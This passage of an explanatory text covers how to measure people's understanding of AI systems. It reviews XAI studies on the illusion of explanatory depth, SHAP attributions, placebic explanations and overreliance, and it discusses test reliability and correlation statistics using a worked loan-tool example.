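The third cause is also a reason for some caution about people's ratings of how well they operate a system. An AI system's output can look finished when it isn't, so using one is not always like booking a flight. A programmer who accepts an agent's code without noticing a defect may rate themselves highly on a task they have failed.

### Ratings before and after a test

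Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website where people ask strangers for loans. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents.

The screen showed 16 loan requests in a table. SHAP, an attribution method, calculated how far each feature moved the prediction up or down from the average risk of 32 percent. The table showed features that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in blue. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

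Participants rated their understanding on a 7-point scale, and the researchers described three of the levels. At level 1, people think they can name the model's features and what it predicts. At level 4, they think they understand the relative importance of the features, and at level 7 they think they understand the exact importance of each value and any interactions. For the loan tool, a 4 would mean knowing that the payment record matters more than income, and a 7 would include knowing about the 15-point bonus.

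Forty people took part by video call with a supervisor, and 107 took part online without a supervisor. The online group first spent up to five minutes studying predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took a prediction test, and saw their results alongside the model's answers.

| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
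|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would on average get

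6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.87

questions right. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. After correcting for chance, these scores are only 16 and 13 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing the results did in both. This makes sense, because a person who predicts the wrong range doesn't learn of the mistake until they see the answer. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. By the end, 25 of the 40 supervised participants and 77 of the 107 online participants rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

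The drop in ratings after writing an explanation is better evidence for an illusion of explanatory depth than the drop after the test, because people discovered the gaps themselves. Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning that they had answered three of eight questions correctly. No group gave repeated ratings without explaining anything or taking a test, so some of the change could come from the repetition.

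People probably did overrate themselves in the first ratings, but it is also hard to say by how much, because a rating of 4.60 and a score of 2.85 out of 8 are in different units. Someone who knows which features matter most deserves a 4 on the rating scale, but could easily miss the right range for a particular borrower. The supervised group's answers were off by about one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

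### How attribution hides an interaction

Chromik and colleagues suspected that SHAP encourages overconfidence because it reduces complex behaviour to one simple number per feature. The loan tool is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose its four types of applicant are equally common, so the average score is

(30 + 50 + 40 + 75) / 4 = 48.75

SHAP can measure each feature's share from this average, as it did in the study. The calculation averages over the possible values of any feature it has not yet taken into account. The 27.5-point share for the strongest applicant's payment record came instead from a comparison with an applicant who had neither advantage.

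Take an applicant with no missed payments and a high income. If the payment record comes first, income is still unknown, and the average score for a clean record is (50 + 75) / 2 = 62.5. If the record comes second, the starting point is the average for a high income, (40 + 75) / 2 = 57.5. The record's share is the average of the two increases:

record first: 62.5 − 48.75 = 13.75

record second: 75 − 57.5 = 17.5

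share = (13.75 + 17.5) / 2 = 15.625

Now take an applicant with the same clean record but without a high income. The first step is the same. In the second, the starting point is the average for applicants without a high income, (30 + 50) / 2 = 40:

record first: 62.5 − 48.75 = 13.75

record second: 50 − 40 = 10

share = (13.75 + 10) / 2 = 11.875

The same calculation gives the other shares:

| No missed payments | High income | Score | Payment record's share | Income's share |
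|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 75 | +15.625 | +10.625 |
| Yes | No | 50 | +11.875 | −10.625 |
| No | Yes | 40 | −15.625 | +6.875 |
| No | No | 30 | −11.875 | −6.875 |

In every row, the two shares add up to the difference between the score and 48.75, so the explanation is accurate in that sense. But without the 15-point bonus, everyone with a clean record would get a share of exactly 10 for it. The bonus adds 5.625 to the first applicant's share and 1.875 to the second's, even though the second applicant doesn't receive it. A clerk looking at "payment record: +15.625" can't tell how much of it comes from the record alone.

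A clerk who only sees explanations for approved applicants will see the same two numbers every time and have no reason to suspect an interaction. Comparing different applicants helps, but the clerk has to do it carefully. Among people with a high income, a clean record raises the score by 35 points, from 40 to 75, but the payment record's share rises by only 31.25 points. The other 3.75 points appear in the income column, even though the applicants being compared have the same income.

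Six of the study's participants thought aloud as they explored. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that another feature also mattered. Others assumed that the effect of having more dependents would steadily rise or fall, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

### Reading too much into an explanation

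People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. For example, an applicant with a clean payment record might read in the loan tool's explanation that a high income would have led to approval. This counterfactual explanation is true, but the applicant might wrongly conclude from it that income matters more than the payment record. A clean record is worth twice as many points as a high income.

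*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied mistakes of this kind with 200 people online. The study used four types of explanation: a description of the model's architecture, a picture of how the model divides up the possible inputs, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. The models were simple enough that the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open, and they rated their confidence.

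People found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than what it left open. Feature importance and the picture were the easiest to understand, but people also read the most into them. People who correctly judged what an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who didn't. But when judging what it left open, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

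Some of the reversal may occur because a person who feels unsure is more likely to doubt that an explanation supports a statement, and for the second kind of statement doubt was correct. Still, an examiner who asks only about what the explanation conveys will find that confidence and accuracy go together, and may trust the ratings too much. The examiner can reduce this risk by including a few statements that the explanation doesn't settle, with "the explanation does not say" as a possible answer.

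Explanations can inflate people's opinion of the system as well as of themselves. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, had 160 people judge AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw every picture in colour, but the researchers secretly gave the systems some of them in black and white. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw explanations, some of which mentioned colours the system could not have seen. The researchers had hoped the explanations would help people notice the missing colour, but people who saw them generally rated the systems as more competent, whether or not the systems had received colour.

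Sieker and colleagues asked people to rate specific abilities of a system, including whether it correctly identified colours. These ratings have right answers, so an examiner can check them directly, unlike the statement "I understand the system".

### Explanations that explain nothing

If ratings measured understanding, people should rate an empty explanation lower than an informative one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test with ten more. During practice, a third of them received no explanations, a third received empty ("placebic") ones and a third received informative ("actionable") ones.

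A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no new information. For a person who should claim at 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments.

| Result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
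|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group did significantly better in the test than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Compared with people who received no explanations, it earned significantly higher bonus payments, but its average error was not significantly lower. Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The equivalence test, for a difference of less than half a point on a 7-point scale, was only just significant (*p* = 0.048).

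Some other ratings were more closely related to error. People who felt the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors (*r* = −0.32), as did people who felt the practice had prepared them well (*r* = −0.39). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relationship with error (*r* = −0.07). However, participants gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error on every answer, so they may simply have been reporting how well they had done. Asking for the ratings before the test would have shown whether people could tell how much they had learned.

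The study was about pension rules and did not require anyone to know how an AI system worked internally. It is still a reason to be careful with satisfaction questions, because someone can enjoy using an agent and be content with its explanations without having learned anything from them.

### The same answer from a chatbot

The source of an explanation may also affect how well people think they understand it. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment with 102 university students. They predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations and then rated them. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers prepared by the researchers. A second group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing.

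*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports that the difference between participants' predictions and their later self-ratings was largest in the chatbot group. This group also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that received the texts directly. Both groups had the same information, so the difference seems to come from how they got it. Perhaps people read a text less carefully when they can ask for it again.

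However, a large drop in ratings can mean that people started out too confident, that they judged their own work accurately at the end, or both. If the chatbot group wrote worse explanations, its members had good reason to rate themselves lower afterwards.

### Ratings compared with test scores

Two recent studies measured satisfaction, self-rated understanding and tested understanding in the same people. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (2025), Hein, Ullrich and colleagues showed 293 people mock-ups of a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Some people saw a short text about how the app produced its forecast or advice, some a graph with the same information, and some neither. Everyone rated the statement "I have understood the functioning of the app" and then chose the best of four descriptions of how it worked.

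People rated their understanding of the app 6.05 out of 7 on average, and they chose the right description 72 percent of the time. The correlation between the two was only 0.13, so self-rated understanding accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in test results. People who were more satisfied with the explanation tended to rate their understanding higher (*r* = 0.48), but they did not do significantly better on the test (*r* = 0.08).

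The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.13. The test had only one question per app, so luck strongly influenced each person's score, and such random error lowers a correlation. Comparing groups avoids much of this problem. People who saw no explanation were 24 percentage points less likely to choose the right description than people who read the text, but they did not rate their understanding significantly lower.

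Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, found differences between groups in ratings but not in test results. They gave 64 students in technical subjects half an hour to work out how a model classified examples with abstract features labelled A to E. All the students could request counterfactuals as often as they liked. The settings for generating the counterfactuals were fixed in one group, varied at random by the computer in another, and adjusted by the students with sliders in the third.

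| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | Student-controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding, out of about 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |

Only the self-ratings differed significantly, with the fixed group rating itself higher than the student-controlled group. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth. That is possible, but the student-controlled group also reported more mental effort and frustration, and its members may have underrated themselves because the task felt hard.

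The question may also have meant different things to different groups. Students rated whether they understood "how the application's algorithm works", while the test covered the model's features and predictions. Students with sliders could easily have taken the algorithm to include the part that turned slider settings into counterfactuals, which the test did not cover. They could then have done well on the test and still truthfully given a low rating.

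### How to use ratings

Ratings are useful if the examiner collects them at the right moments and compares them with a test of the same thing. Operating the system and understanding how it works need separate questions. For example, a clerk might rate the statements "I could handle an application with a disputed payment without help" and "I could explain how the tool combines the payment record and income". Each question should describe a concrete ability, and it helps to explain what the lowest, middle and highest ratings mean.

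The examiner should ask the person to rate their understanding, explain the system, and then rate their understanding again. The explanation needs to be demanding enough to expose gaps. "Explain to a new colleague why this applicant scores 75 and that one scores 50" is harder to bluff than "Explain how the tool works", which people can answer vaguely. Supervision probably helps too, because writing an explanation made little difference to the ratings of Chromik and colleagues' online group. The person should give the second rating before seeing any test results, since a later rating mostly reflects the score.

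To compare ratings with a test, the examiner needs both in the same units. The simplest way is to show the person a sample question and ask how many of the test questions they expect to get right:

gap = expected score − actual score

Suppose three clerks take a test of 20 questions about the loan tool's rule, and all get 12 right:

| Clerk | Expected before explaining | Expected after explaining | Actual score | Gap before | Gap after |
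|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0 | −1 |

All three know equally little about the rule, but B is the most likely to confidently give an applicant a wrong explanation. A became more realistic just by trying to explain the tool, while B may need to see the results.

A small gap for one person doesn't mean much, because a clerk who would get 60 percent right in the long run will often score two questions higher or lower on a 20-question test by luck. Group averages are more stable, but overconfident and underconfident people can cancel each other out, so the report should also include how many people had a large gap in each direction.

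Asking people how confident they are in each answer shows which false beliefs they are sure of. Kulesza and colleagues collected such ratings in their music-recommender study and combined them with correctness in a single score. Keeping the two separate is better for finding overconfidence. If most clerks are wrongly certain that the two advantages simply add up, the lender knows to teach that part of the rule first.

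## What to conclude when the measures disagree

An examiner who tests the same clerks in several ways will sometimes get conflicting results. A clerk may process every file correctly but be unable to describe the tool's rule, or predict the tool's decisions but still accept its mistakes. The clerk may have one kind of understanding without the other, or one of the tests may be bad, so the examiner should check the tests before drawing conclusions about the clerk.

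### Predicting an AI's answers and making decisions with it

Prediction tests are easier to run than studies of people making real decisions with a system, so researchers often use them instead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, checked whether the two methods give the same results. The task was to decide whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. For half the photographs, it explained its answer by showing four similar meals. For the other half, it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

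In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from the explanations. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers and explanations to help them.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
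| Preferred this explanation when predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this explanation when judging meals | 37% | 63% |

The prediction experiment suggests that the two explanations, similar meals and ingredient lists, are equally good. But people judging meals rejected wrong advice more often when they saw similar meals (*p* = 0.01), even though most of them preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

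The researchers think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. In a smaller study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Asking people to think aloud during an operating test may therefore change how they operate the system.

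The two experiments disagree less than it first appears. Using the shares of right and wrong advice, overall accuracy in judging meals was

similar meals: 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74.25%

ingredient lists: 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 = 72.75%

This difference is not significant, so the explanations also tied on overall accuracy when people made real decisions. They differed only when the AI was wrong.

It is also doubtful that the prediction test measured what participants had learned from the explanations. Participants could see each meal's true fat content, and someone who always gave the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly 75 percent of the time, but participants were right only 64 percent of the time. Because different people took part in the two experiments, the results don't show whether good predictors make good decisions.

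### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

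In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they did not follow the model more closely than the others did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

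To see whether people could correct a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too high, because the model adds the full amount for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The effect was small. The published statistics imply that seeing the formula accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second. It also depends on one very odd apartment. A less unusual one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showed no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction.

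Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange layout. People's guesses about what the model would predict may also have influenced their own final estimates. Those who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price. That assumption was wrong, but the low guess may have helped them reach a more sensible estimate. A false belief about how a system works can therefore lead someone to predict its output less accurately and still make a better decision.

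The last two experiments support this account. When people estimated all the prices before learning about the model, seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth experiment, people did not guess the model's predictions, and again those who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than those who didn't. The difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so the people who saw the formula could correct the model but had often failed to notice its mistake.

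The researchers themselves had used the formula to work out which apartments the model would overprice. So knowing how a model works can help someone look for its weaknesses, but displaying the formula can hinder people making routine decisions.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends prediction tests as a minimal requirement, arguing that if explanations can't help people predict an AI's decisions in a controlled setting, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument applies to tasks where people can't use what they already know, so the experiments with meals and apartments don't refute it. But in most jobs people can use their own knowledge, as they can when judging meals or apartments, so a failed prediction test is weak evidence that someone will make bad decisions.

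### Understanding a system and relying on it

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people understand an AI system better if they can ask it questions. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI's advice was correct for seven of the ten applications. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a chat run by GPT-4.

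The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. On the study's one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group that had explanations.

The table shows the groups' final accuracy and their averages on the two measures of reliance that compare people's first and final answers.

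| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat that discussed the user's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who had explanations were more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the GPT-4 group did so most often.

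People who scored higher on the objective measure were more accurate (*r* = 0.33) but less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice (*r* = −0.30). Understanding the AI may make people rely on it too much, but the result could also come from how understanding was measured. The measure appears to compare the three features that people said had influenced their own decisions with the features that most influenced the AI. Someone who knew what the AI relied on, but disagreed with it, would get a low score. High scorers may have thought about loans as the AI did, which would make them agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Asking people which features had influenced the AI would have been a better test of understanding.

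He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. That is plausible, but unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not test for it. The study therefore shows that explanations increased overreliance, but not why.

### Knowing about AI and reading an explanation

People who know a lot about AI can also misjudge a particular system. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three moved identically, but in the on-screen explanations, one gave reasons in plain English, one only announced its moves, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

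The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, so they could show which move it rated highest but not why. The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults, though only a few had worked out what the numbers meant. Across all five questions, the students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice those of the other group.

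People without an AI background also read too much into the numbers, but for a different reason. Some thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

Ehsan and colleagues asked only for rankings and reasons, so they did not measure whether the students could operate the robots or describe how the robots worked. Also, one group came from a university course and the other from a website for paid online tasks, although they were similar in age and education. The study is still a good reason not to let a high score on a general AI test override a low score on a test about a specific tool.

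Results like these need more replication. Nava Tintarev notes in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar for XAI researchers, that the field has few replication studies. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their own experiments, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same problem with visible formulas in three of their four experiments. The results from Delft and from Ehsan and colleagues each come from a single study.

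### Four combinations of results

Suppose a lender gives its clerks two tests, one on operating the loan tool and one on how the tool works. Each combination of results has several possible causes, and a further test can help tell them apart.

| Operating test | Structural test | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The clerk has both kinds of understanding, or both tests were too easy | An unfamiliar fault and a question about a change to the rule |
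| Pass | Fail | The clerk learned only the procedures, relied on hints on the screen, or can't put the rule into words | The same kind of files without hints, and a structural task that needs no writing |
| Fail | Pass | The clerk doesn't know the procedures, can't apply the rule, memorised the answers, or didn't notice the problem | A similar file with a warning, then one with the manual open |
| Fail | Fail | The clerk learned neither, misread the questions, or faced tests that were too hard | Easier questions, asked aloud |

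Passing both tests suggests that a clerk knows how the tool works but doesn't prove it, because a clerk with a false idea of the tool's rule can still predict all its current decisions.

When a clerk passes only the operating test, the examiner should check whether the clerk knows more than they can say. Buschmeier and colleagues describe research in which some people learning mathematics couldn't solve a problem or explain their answer, but made gestures that expressed the right idea. These learners were more likely to benefit from further teaching. The examiner could give the clerk a card for each type of applicant and ask them to order the cards by score, then rearrange them to show the order without the 15-point bonus. If the clerk can't do this either, they probably don't know the rule. That may not matter, because the sample requirement for clerks doesn't include knowing the weights.

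When a clerk passes only the structural test, a warning helps the examiner find the cause. Suppose the clerk accepts a refusal that the system made because a payment was wrongly recorded as missed. The examiner can give the clerk a similar file with the message "Check the payment record". If the clerk now corrects the error, the problem was failing to notice it. If the clerk finds the error but doesn't know what to do, the examiner can provide the manual. A clerk who succeeds with the manual may only need to learn where to look in it, while one who still fails needs practice with the procedure.

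### Tests with different content or difficulty

Two tests can disagree because they cover different things. If the operating test is about overtime and the structural test is about the 15-point bonus, a clerk may pass one and fail the other because their training covered only one subject. To find out whether clerks can use what they know about the rule, the examiner should base both tests on the same part of it.

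A disputed missed payment is a good case for testing both kinds of knowledge. In the operating test, the clerk decides whether to tell an applicant with a modest income the result now or wait for the record check. In the structural test, the clerk explains why the check can't change that applicant's result but could change the result for someone with a high income. A clerk who explains this correctly but tells the modest-income applicant to wait isn't using what they know.

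Differences in difficulty can also look like differences in understanding. Imagine that two tests measure exactly the same ability, with no error, but the structural test is harder. Of 100 clerks, 80 pass the operating test and 40 pass the structural test. Everyone who passes the harder test also passes the easier one, so the results are:

| | Passes structural test | Fails structural test |
|---|---|---|
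| Passes operating test | 40 | 40 |
| Fails operating test | 0 | 20 |

Forty clerks seem able to operate the tool without understanding how it works. If one test is harder than the other, this could happen even if both measure the same ability, and so could the correlation of only 0.41 between passing one test and passing the other. Clerks who pass the harder test and fail the easier one are better evidence of two separate abilities, because difficulty alone can't explain their results, but there must be more of them than chance would produce.

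Comparing full scores instead of passes and fails reduces this problem. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend analysing each question separately, because questions differ in difficulty. The examiner can then see, for instance, that nearly all the disagreement comes from one hard question about the bonus. But a single question is too unreliable for judging an individual clerk.

Floor and ceiling effects occur when a test is far too hard or far too easy for the people taking it. If 29 of 30 clerks get every routine file right, the examiner can't learn much from their operating scores about how operating skill relates to structural knowledge, and needs to test them on harder files before concluding that the two are unrelated. If almost nobody can describe the rule, the examiner needs to add some easier questions to the structural test, such as which two facts the tool uses.

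### Short and unreliable tests

Luck also causes disagreement. Suppose a clerk would get 70 percent of questions right in the long run on each of two tests, and each test has ten questions and a pass mark of seven. The clerk has a 65 percent chance of passing each test. The chance of passing exactly one of them is

2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455

or about 46 percent. Almost half the clerks at this level would therefore get conflicting results, even though they are equally good at both tests.

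A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from luck and other passing influences. It ranges from 0, when all the variation comes from passing influences, to 1, when none of it does. Researchers can estimate it by giving people two equivalent versions of the test and correlating their scores.

Low reliability makes the correlation between two tests look weaker than it is:

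observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose operational and structural understanding have a true correlation of 0.7, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. On average, the examiner will see a correlation of

0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7 × 0.548 = 0.38

The true correlation means that one kind of understanding accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the other, but the observed correlation suggests only about 15 percent. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities would limit the observed correlation to about 0.55.

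Adding questions of the same quality helps. If a test has reliability *r*, a version *k* times as long has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Length of both tests | Reliability of operating test | Reliability of structural test | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Doubled | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Four times as long | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

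Many published measures are very short. In the Delft study, the AI was wrong about only three applications, so each person's score for resisting wrong advice came from three decisions at most. Each of the three self-ratings of understanding came from a single question. Measures this short can be good enough for comparing large groups, because luck tends to average out, but they are unreliable for individuals.

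An examiner can reverse the calculation and divide the observed correlation by 0.548 to estimate the true one. This works only if the reliability estimates are accurate and the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If both tests contain long written questions, clerks who are tired that day will score lower on both, and the observed correlation will be too high.

### What a non-significant correlation shows

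In a small study, the lack of a significant correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure different things, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose 20 clerks take the original tests and the observed correlation is 0.38. The *p* value is about 0.10, so the result isn't significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.70. That interval includes both zero and 0.55, the correlation these tests would show if they measured exactly the same thing, so the data don't rule out either possibility.

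If the true correlation is 0.7, a study of this size would find a significant result less than 40 percent of the time. It would need about 52 clerks to have an 80 percent chance.

To show that the two kinds of understanding differ, the examiner needs a correlation clearly below the maximum that the tests' reliabilities allow. Suppose 200 clerks take the tests and the correlation is 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.28. Dividing by that maximum, 0.548, puts the true correlation between about 0.02 and 0.52, if the reliability estimates are accurate. This would be good evidence that the tests measure different things, but it wouldn't show that the difference is between operating a tool and knowing how it works. One test might mainly measure reading, for example.

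### A study that could separate the two kinds

A stronger study would give the same people several tests of each kind. If every operating test is practical and every structural test is written, a weak correlation between them may only show that some people are better at written tests. The examiner should therefore use both formats for both kinds of understanding:

| | Written | Practical |
|---|---|---|
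| Operational | Choose what to do with a described file | Process files in the tool |
| Structural | Describe how the tool reaches a decision | Adjust a copy of the tool to approve a given set of applicants |

Suppose that, after correction for reliability, the two operating tests correlate at 0.8, as do the two structural tests, but each operating test correlates with each structural test at only 0.4. This would support the view that the tests measure two kinds of understanding. If instead the highest correlations were between the two written tests and between the two practical tests, the format would affect scores more than the kind of understanding.

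*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* uses part of this approach. The same people predict an AI's decisions and then describe the rule they think it follows, so the researchers can check whether people who predict well can also state the rule. If participants also had to operate the system, the researchers could compare both abilities with how well they use it.

Correlations still don't show what happens when people learn something new. For that, the examiner can randomly assign people to different lessons of equal length. One group learns what to do about disputed payments as a list of steps, without reasons. A second learns the tool's rule but no steps. A third gets an unrelated lesson. If the two kinds of understanding are completely separate, the results compared with the third group should look like this:

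| Lesson | Deciding what to do about a disputed payment | Explaining whether the dispute affects the result | Entering overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | Better | No change | No change |
| Rule only | No change | Better | No change |

The examiner needs both rows, because if only the rule lesson had a selective effect, the structural test might just be more sensitive to any kind of teaching. That explanation fails if the steps lesson improves only the operating test. Neither lesson covers overtime, so if either group improves on the overtime questions, its lesson probably made people try harder.

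The rule group may also get better at handling disputed payments, since people who know the rule can work out what to do. Kieras and Bovair's theory predicts this. Such a result would mean that the two kinds of understanding are connected. If learning the steps did not help people explain the rule, the results would also show that the two are not the same. Kulesza and colleagues' music-recommender study can't show this pattern because everyone in it learned how to operate the system.

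Concluding that there was "no change" requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any improvement that would matter to the lender, not just a non-significant difference. Even a medium-sized improvement, half a standard deviation, takes about 64 people per group to detect with 80 percent probability. If the half-standard-deviation improvement is in people's actual understanding, and the test's reliability is 0.5, the number needed roughly doubles.

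### If the two kinds depend on each other

Buschmeier and colleagues, who think that knowing that and knowing how depend on each other, would expect the two kinds of understanding to be hard to separate. Besides skills that become automatic and harder to explain, they describe two other patterns:

- A person does more with outside help while their comprehension stays about the same. For example, someone who can't program may learn to run a script by pasting in ready-made commands. Buschmeier and colleagues think this works only up to a point.
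- A person first learns to do something and understands it better later, after further explanation.

On this view, a gap between two test scores may be a stage in learning. A new clerk who passes only the operating test might be able to explain the rule a few months later, and an experienced clerk who fails the structural test might once have passed it. The teaching study could also mislead if the examiner tests people only right after the lesson, before one kind of understanding has had time to affect the other.

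Knowing how to operate a system and knowing how it works can support each other, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after a few weeks of work, but not to combine them. A doctor measures both height and weight, even though they are related and each affects what the doctor concludes from the other. Separate tests can likewise show whether a clerk needs a lesson on procedures or on the rule.

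The dispute also depends partly on what people are supposed to comprehend. Buschmeier and colleagues' claim about skill and comprehension is more convincing for knowledge of lending than for knowledge of the tool's rule. To test it fairly, the examiner would need to score clerks separately on operating the tool, knowing how it works and knowing about lending. If knowledge of lending predicts operating skill and knowledge of the tool's rule adds nothing to that prediction, their claim could be right and the lender could still leave the weights out of the clerks' training.
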